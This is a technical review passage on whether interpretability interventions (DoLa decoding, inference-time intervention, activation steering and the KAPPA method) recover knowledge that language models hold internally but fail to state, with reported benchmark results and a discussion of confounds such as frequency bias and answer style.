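When DoLa corrects an error, there are two natural explanations. The earlier layer may reflect how common each token is, in which case subtracting it removes a frequency bias. Or the later layers may add facts about the subject, in which case the subtraction isolates those facts. Both explanations predict the same numbers for "Seattle" and "Olympia". Both also require the later layers to raise the right answer relative to the wrong one, so DoLa's successes on Llama 1 are hard to reconcile with the claim that late layers generally suppress correct answers.

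The gains on TruthfulQA fit the frequency account fairly well because the benchmark's wrong answers are popular falsehoods. The much weaker effect on ordinary trivia fits it too. But none of these experiments measured how common the wrong answers were. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by replacing the earlier layer with the answer's probability when no question is given. If frequency fully explained the gains, this should work about as well.

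Results from GPT-2 suggest that the frequency bias isn't always in the early layers. Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa reduced GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on FACTOR's news passages from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They propose that small models store too little knowledge for the differences between their layers to be useful. That could explain why DoLa didn't help, but it hardly explains why accuracy fell so far. Lv and colleagues had found that the last layer of GPT-2 models adds support for frequent tokens. Subtracting an earlier layer's predictions would then favor those tokens instead of removing the bias, although nobody has shown that this caused the drop.

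DoLa's failures are harder to interpret. When it leaves a wrong answer unchanged, the model may have no better answer, the better answer's probability may be below the cut-off, or the earlier layer's distribution may be too flat to affect the ranking. Only the first explanation would be evidence that the model lacks hidden knowledge.

Ratings would help separate these cases, but the main tests of DoLa scored only outputs, and Huang and colleagues' probes don't compare candidate answers. A direct test would collect the model's prompted and internal ratings of both its original answer and the correct one, then apply DoLa. If DoLa mostly corrected errors where the ratings already favoured the right answer, it would be closing the gap between the model's answers and its ratings. If it corrected other errors just as often, its accuracy gains would have little to do with those ratings.

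## What does activation steering recover?

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states while the model runs, whereas DoLa changes the output probabilities after the network has computed them. The vector often comes from a probe, so researchers can use steering to test whether the model uses the information the probe detects. If moving the hidden states along the probe's direction makes the model write the right answer, that direction affects the output.

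Correcting errors by steering is most informative when one vector fixes errors on many different questions. Ignoring rescaling, a vector added just before the unembedding would change each token's logit by a fixed amount, whatever the question. It might add 2 to "Volvo" and nothing to "Olympia". One vector can turn both "BMW" into "Volvo" and "Seattle" into "Olympia" only if later layers combine it with information about each question, and that information has to come from the model. The argument is weaker when the right answers resemble one another, because the vector would then only need to make answers of that kind more likely.

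### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered LLaMA-7B towards true answers on TruthfulQA. They had found that their probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. That figure overstates the difference, because guessing would give a probe 50% accuracy.

"Inference-Time Intervention" ran LLaMA-7B on questions paired with true or false answers and recorded the output of each of its 1,024 attention heads at the last token. It then trained a linear probe on each head. Most probes did little better than chance, but the best was 83.3% accurate. The method kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these, the steering direction was the average output for true answers minus the average for false ones, which worked better than using the probe's weights.

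At every token the model writes, the method adds this direction to the output of each chosen head. The residual stream after the attention step is then

x′ = x + Σₕ Qₕ (aₕ + α σₕ θₕ)

Here x is the stream before the step, aₕ is the output of head h, and Qₕ is the matrix that writes this output back into the stream. θₕ is the steering direction, scaled to length 1 for the 48 selected heads and set to zero for the rest. σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α is the strength. Li, Patel and colleagues chose α = 15, which shifts each selected head's output by 15 standard deviations.

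In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering doubled the score for answers that were both true and informative, from 32.5% to 65.1%. But accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the test rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. We would expect a larger gain there if steering had mainly helped the model tell true statements from false ones, so some of the improvement in written answers probably came from a change in the kind of answer the model wrote.

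Activation steering makes a model's answers more truthful but less informative, and stronger steering increases both effects. With Vicuna, a LLaMA variant, truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, while the combined score, which multiplies the truthful and informative rates, rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. The share of informative answers must therefore have fallen from about 93% to 84%.

Li, Patel and colleagues ran two controls. Steering along random directions hardly changed the scores, so disturbing the heads is not enough by itself to raise them. They also applied the TruthfulQA directions to other datasets, where the model had to choose between definite answers and couldn't gain by declining to answer. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU.

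*Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports similar gains for Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering with directions from TruthfulQA raised the share of the score that went to true options from 49.5% to 56.5% on Natural Questions and from 61.2% to 66.5% on TriviaQA. Greater caution can't easily explain these gains, but a preference for a certain style could, because somebody had to make up the wrong options and they may have features in common. Both tests scored listed answers, so they don't show that a steered model would write more correct answers.

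Steering's advantage over simpler methods may not last as models improve. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Kurzeja and a co-author describe training steering vectors for Google's Gemini 1.5 models. The vectors raised the first version's TruthfulQA scores by more than 10%. After an update, the models responded much better to prompting, and steering no longer beat it. Kurzeja and the co-author also question whether TruthfulQA measures truthfulness.

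### Errors that a probe detects and steering doesn't fix

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied errors on questions that the model usually answered correctly. Llama 3.1 8B answered each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times, reasoning at length. When at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking". A probe could tell these errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

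Liu then steered the model on 1,273 test questions, using 29 combinations of direction, layer and strength. The directions came from probe weights or from the average difference between states for right and wrong answers.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Direction matched to the type of error, one layer | −0.2 |
| The same, three layers | +0.2 |
| The same, five layers | −1.6 |
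| Directions read at the end of the prompt | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| One "correct minus wrong" direction for all errors | −12.1 |
| Removing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Removing random directions (average of ten) | +0.3 |

None of the small gains was statistically reliable. Each test could have missed a gain of about two points but would have detected a large one. Nine steering settings on Qwen 2.5 7B each changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction, and steering also failed on science questions from MMLU.

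In the three conditions for which Liu compared full answers, the interventions changed 38% to 56% of them, and the model chose one answer option more often. Adding a refusal direction with the same code changed the model's behaviour as expected, so a programming error can't explain the failure.

Liu's explanation is that the direction overlaps with the computation the model needs to answer at all. Consistent with this, removing the direction lowered accuracy, while removing random directions did not. The timing of the signal may also matter. At the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, a probe told overthinking from other errors only 54.4% of the time, close to chance. If the signal forms while the model writes, there may be little for steering to recover at the start.

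The same states were useful for choosing between finished answers. Picking the answer that a correctness probe rated highest out of ten raised accuracy by 5.3 points, while a majority vote raised it by 7.4. Using a small trained network to change the states non-linearly raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so the failure of fixed directions doesn't rule out every intervention.

A simpler reason why a correctness signal might not correct anything is that detecting a wrong answer doesn't identify the right one. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with three million parameters on number puzzles, where this difference is easy to see. One such puzzle is to reach 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. Multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, while multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75 solves the puzzle. The model's internal state could register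 the dead end without containing the solution.

Probes predicted whether the model's final answer would be correct, with an AUC that reached about 0.94 by the time the model finished working. But steering along probe weights, mean differences or vectors trained to make correct answers more likely did not consistently improve the answers. In one test on 256 puzzles, a trained vector corrected five answers and spoiled three, while probe directions on all 22 attention heads corrected three and spoiled seven. Steering the heads that best separated right from wrong answers worked no more reliably than steering randomly chosen heads. Because the model is tiny and the task is search, these results are little evidence of how steering would affect factual recall.

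Other recent experiments had similar results. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction in the looped model whose early reasoning predicted success. None helped consistently, and a vector trained by reinforcement learning did no better than a random one of the same size on 12 new tasks. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found readable correctness signals in six code-writing diffusion models, which refine a whole text in stages, but no dependable gain from steering.

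*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a partial success in medical triage, where a model has to spot hazards. A probe detected the hazards with an AUC of 0.982. One kind of steering did no better than random perturbation. The strongest version of another corrected 19 of the missed hazards, left the other 76% uncorrected, and made the model miss 4 that it had detected. These counts include only cases with a hazard, so making the model more likely to report hazards in general could have produced the same gain.

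*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that vectors built from each of seven prompt types had the intended effect on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual examples.

### Making the model's choice follow the probe

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) reports the clearest gains from steering on newer models. Its method, KAPPA, computes a new change for each question instead of adding the same vector every time.

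Two linear probes were trained on the hidden state just before the model names an option. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 56.7% of the time, while the knowledge probe was right 76.3% of the time. The prediction probe was often more than 90% accurate, so the same hidden state could be used to predict both the model's choice and an answer that was more often correct.

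Each probe has one weight vector per option, and together these vectors span a small subspace of the residual stream. To compare the two probes' subspaces, Park and colleagues found the pair of directions, one from each, with the smallest angle between them. They repeated this with directions perpendicular to the ones already used, and averaged the angles. The average ranges from 0° for identical subspaces to 90° for perpendicular ones. Random subspaces average 88.7°, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

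The average angle was roughly 60° to 80° in the middle layers and close to 90° in the later ones. Across eight benchmarks, the knowledge probe and the model tended to disagree more when the angle was larger. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen 2.5 7B, though the Qwen result was not statistically significant.

Part of this correlation follows from how the probes are trained. When a model is right 91% of the time, the two probes have the same label on 91% of their training examples, so we would expect similar weights. If the model is wrong more often, more of the labels differ, and the weights should differ more too. A large angle between two directions also doesn't prove that they carry different information. Liu found directions 57° to 77° apart that classified errors about equally well.

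KAPPA changes the hidden state so that the prediction probe's scores match those of the knowledge probe. If k is the list of knowledge scores, p is the list of prediction scores and W is the matrix of the prediction probe's weights, the new state is

h′ = h + W (WᵀW)⁻¹ (k − p)

This is the smallest change to h that turns the prediction scores into k. Suppose there are two options, with prediction scores of 3 and 1 and knowledge scores of 1 and 2. The model is about to choose the first option, but the probe scores the second higher. If the two weight vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, the method subtracts 2 along the first and adds 1 along the second. The prediction scores become 1 and 2, and the rest of the state stays the same.

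In practice, Park and colleagues pushed much harder. They multiplied k by 30 when they changed one layer and by 10 when they changed several, so in the example the new scores would be 30 and 60. They applied the change at the last token of the prompt and at every token after it. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent correct:

| Benchmark | No steering | Fixed mean-difference vector | KAPPA, one layer | KAPPA, six layers | Knowledge probe |
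|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 62.3 | 67.8 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Age bias (BBQ) | 59.9 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| Religious bias (BBQ) | 67.6 | 68.8 | 75.7 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 32.6 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Social sciences (MMLU) | 74.0 | 73.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 73.4 |
| Science (MMLU) | 54.7 | 54.9 | 54.3 | 54.2 | 54.9 |

The gains from steering are large on misconceptions and bias, small on maths, and absent on academic knowledge. The MMLU questions are the closest of these benchmarks to ordinary factual recall, and on them the knowledge probe was no more accurate than the model, so there was nothing to recover. This suggests that the gap on TruthfulQA has more to do with the kind of answer a model prefers than with facts it can't retrieve. The result doesn't contradict the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found, because a model that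 can see the options is already judging answers, as it does when prompted to rate them.

Other models also improved on TruthfulQA. Steering six layers raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 58.8% to 64.1%, and the largest model tested, Qwen3 32B, rose from 79.5% to 84.0% with stronger steering at one layer.

These gains show that the prediction subspace helps to control the model's choice. They are weaker evidence that the model could have used the knowledge signal itself, because KAPPA computes that signal outside the network and writes it into the prediction subspace. The signal could equally come from another model. Steering towards a poor signal can also lower accuracy. On maths, Qwen3 14B's knowledge probe was right 56.6% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the model. Changing one layer made the model's answers match the probe's more often, and the model's accuracy fell to 53.0%.

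### From options to free answers

Park and colleagues also removed the options and had Qwen 2.5 7B write its own answers, using the probes they had trained on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 41.7% to 44.2%. On questions about age it barely changed, from 89.7% to 89.9%, and on maths it fell from 91.6% to 90.7%.

On the maths task, Qwen scored 47.8% when it had to pick an option immediately and 91.6% when it could write out its working. The knowledge probe, which reads the model's internal states, scored 50.3%, so writing out the working recovered much more accuracy than probing did.

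It is also unclear what the method does when the model writes an answer without being given options. Park and colleagues showed each question with its options in several orders, so the probes' scores refer to positions on a list, and a push towards "option 2" has no obvious meaning without one. They suggest that the prediction subspace holds more abstract features that later layers turn into words. Probes from TruthfulQA carried over to the age questions, which use different option symbols and have three options instead of four. But most transfers between benchmarks had little effect, and the gain of 2.5 points on written answers could have other causes. They compared the angles with random subspaces but did not steer with random changes of the same size.

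### Has the model retrieved an answer or changed its habits?

Steering may lead a model to the correct answer by helping it retrieve a fact, or by making it more cautious, changing its style, or lowering its threshold for choosing a certain option. Comparing the steering direction with random directions can't separate these explanations, because a direction that makes the model more cautious would pass that test as well as one that helps it retrieve facts.

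A steering vector can even supply the answer. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) describes using steering to give models new facts, such as the name of a user's dog. When asked for the name, a strongly steered model typically replied "I Pepper Pepper Pepper...", whereas a model that had the fact in its prompt answered in a normal sentence. Under the logit lens, the vector favoured "Pepper" only in about the last sixth of the network. Steering made the model say the name, but there was no sign that the model could use the fact.

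Strong steering may also produce effects that don't occur in normal use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, avoid this by setting a feature only to values it takes on real prompts. They copy its value from a prompt where the model shows some behaviour into a similar one where it doesn't, and measure

share transferred = (behaviour after copying − behaviour before) / (behaviour on the source prompt − behaviour before)

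Suppose a model declines 60% of questions about unknown people and 10% of questions about known ones. If copying the feature raises the second rate to 15%, it recovers 5 of the 50 percentage points between the two rates, a share of 0.1.

They applied this test to the features for known and unknown names that earlier researchers had used to make a model refuse or invent facts. The feature for unknown names made Gemma 2 2B decline much more often when pushed far beyond its normal range, but had little effect at normal values. A refusal direction did pass the test, so the method can detect real effects.

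In another of their experiments, Gemma answered questions more accurately when the questions used a thing's common name than when they used a rare alias for it. Copying the "known" feature from the common name to the alias did not recover the lost accuracy, so making a name register as familiar was not enough for Gemma to recall the facts about it. Inference-time intervention has not passed a comparable test, and a shift of fifteen standard deviations is far outside the normal range of a head's output.

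Closed-book questions with one right answer are a good check on caution and style when the model answers in its own words, because it can't get them right by declining or sounding careful. Li, Patel and colleagues used closed-book questions but gave the model a list of answers to choose from. Park and colleagues had their model write its own answers, but to questions about misconceptions, bias and maths.

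The remaining explanation is that steering shifts the model's threshold for choosing one answer over another. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) illustrates how this could go unnoticed. The models it tested failed on almost all contradictions and succeeded on statements that followed. A probe trained to separate successes from failures might therefore detect only which answer the model was about to give, and steering along the probe's direction could push every response towards the other answer.

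The control for activation steering is a fitted constant, like the single number that raised Qwen3-0.6B from 50% to 81% on the logic task. Villuri and colleagues, who did no steering themselves, mention Park and colleagues' method and ask how much of the gap requires access to the hidden states. On the bias questions, the answer may be very little. "Undetermined" is the right option about half the time, but Llama chose it in only 13% to 27% of cases, compared with 38% to 51% for the knowledge probe. Adding a constant to that option's score might achieve much of what KAPPA does. Park and colleagues changed the order of the options, which removes a preference for a position but not a bias against "undetermined". Neither they nor Li, Patel and colleagues compared steering with a fitted constant.
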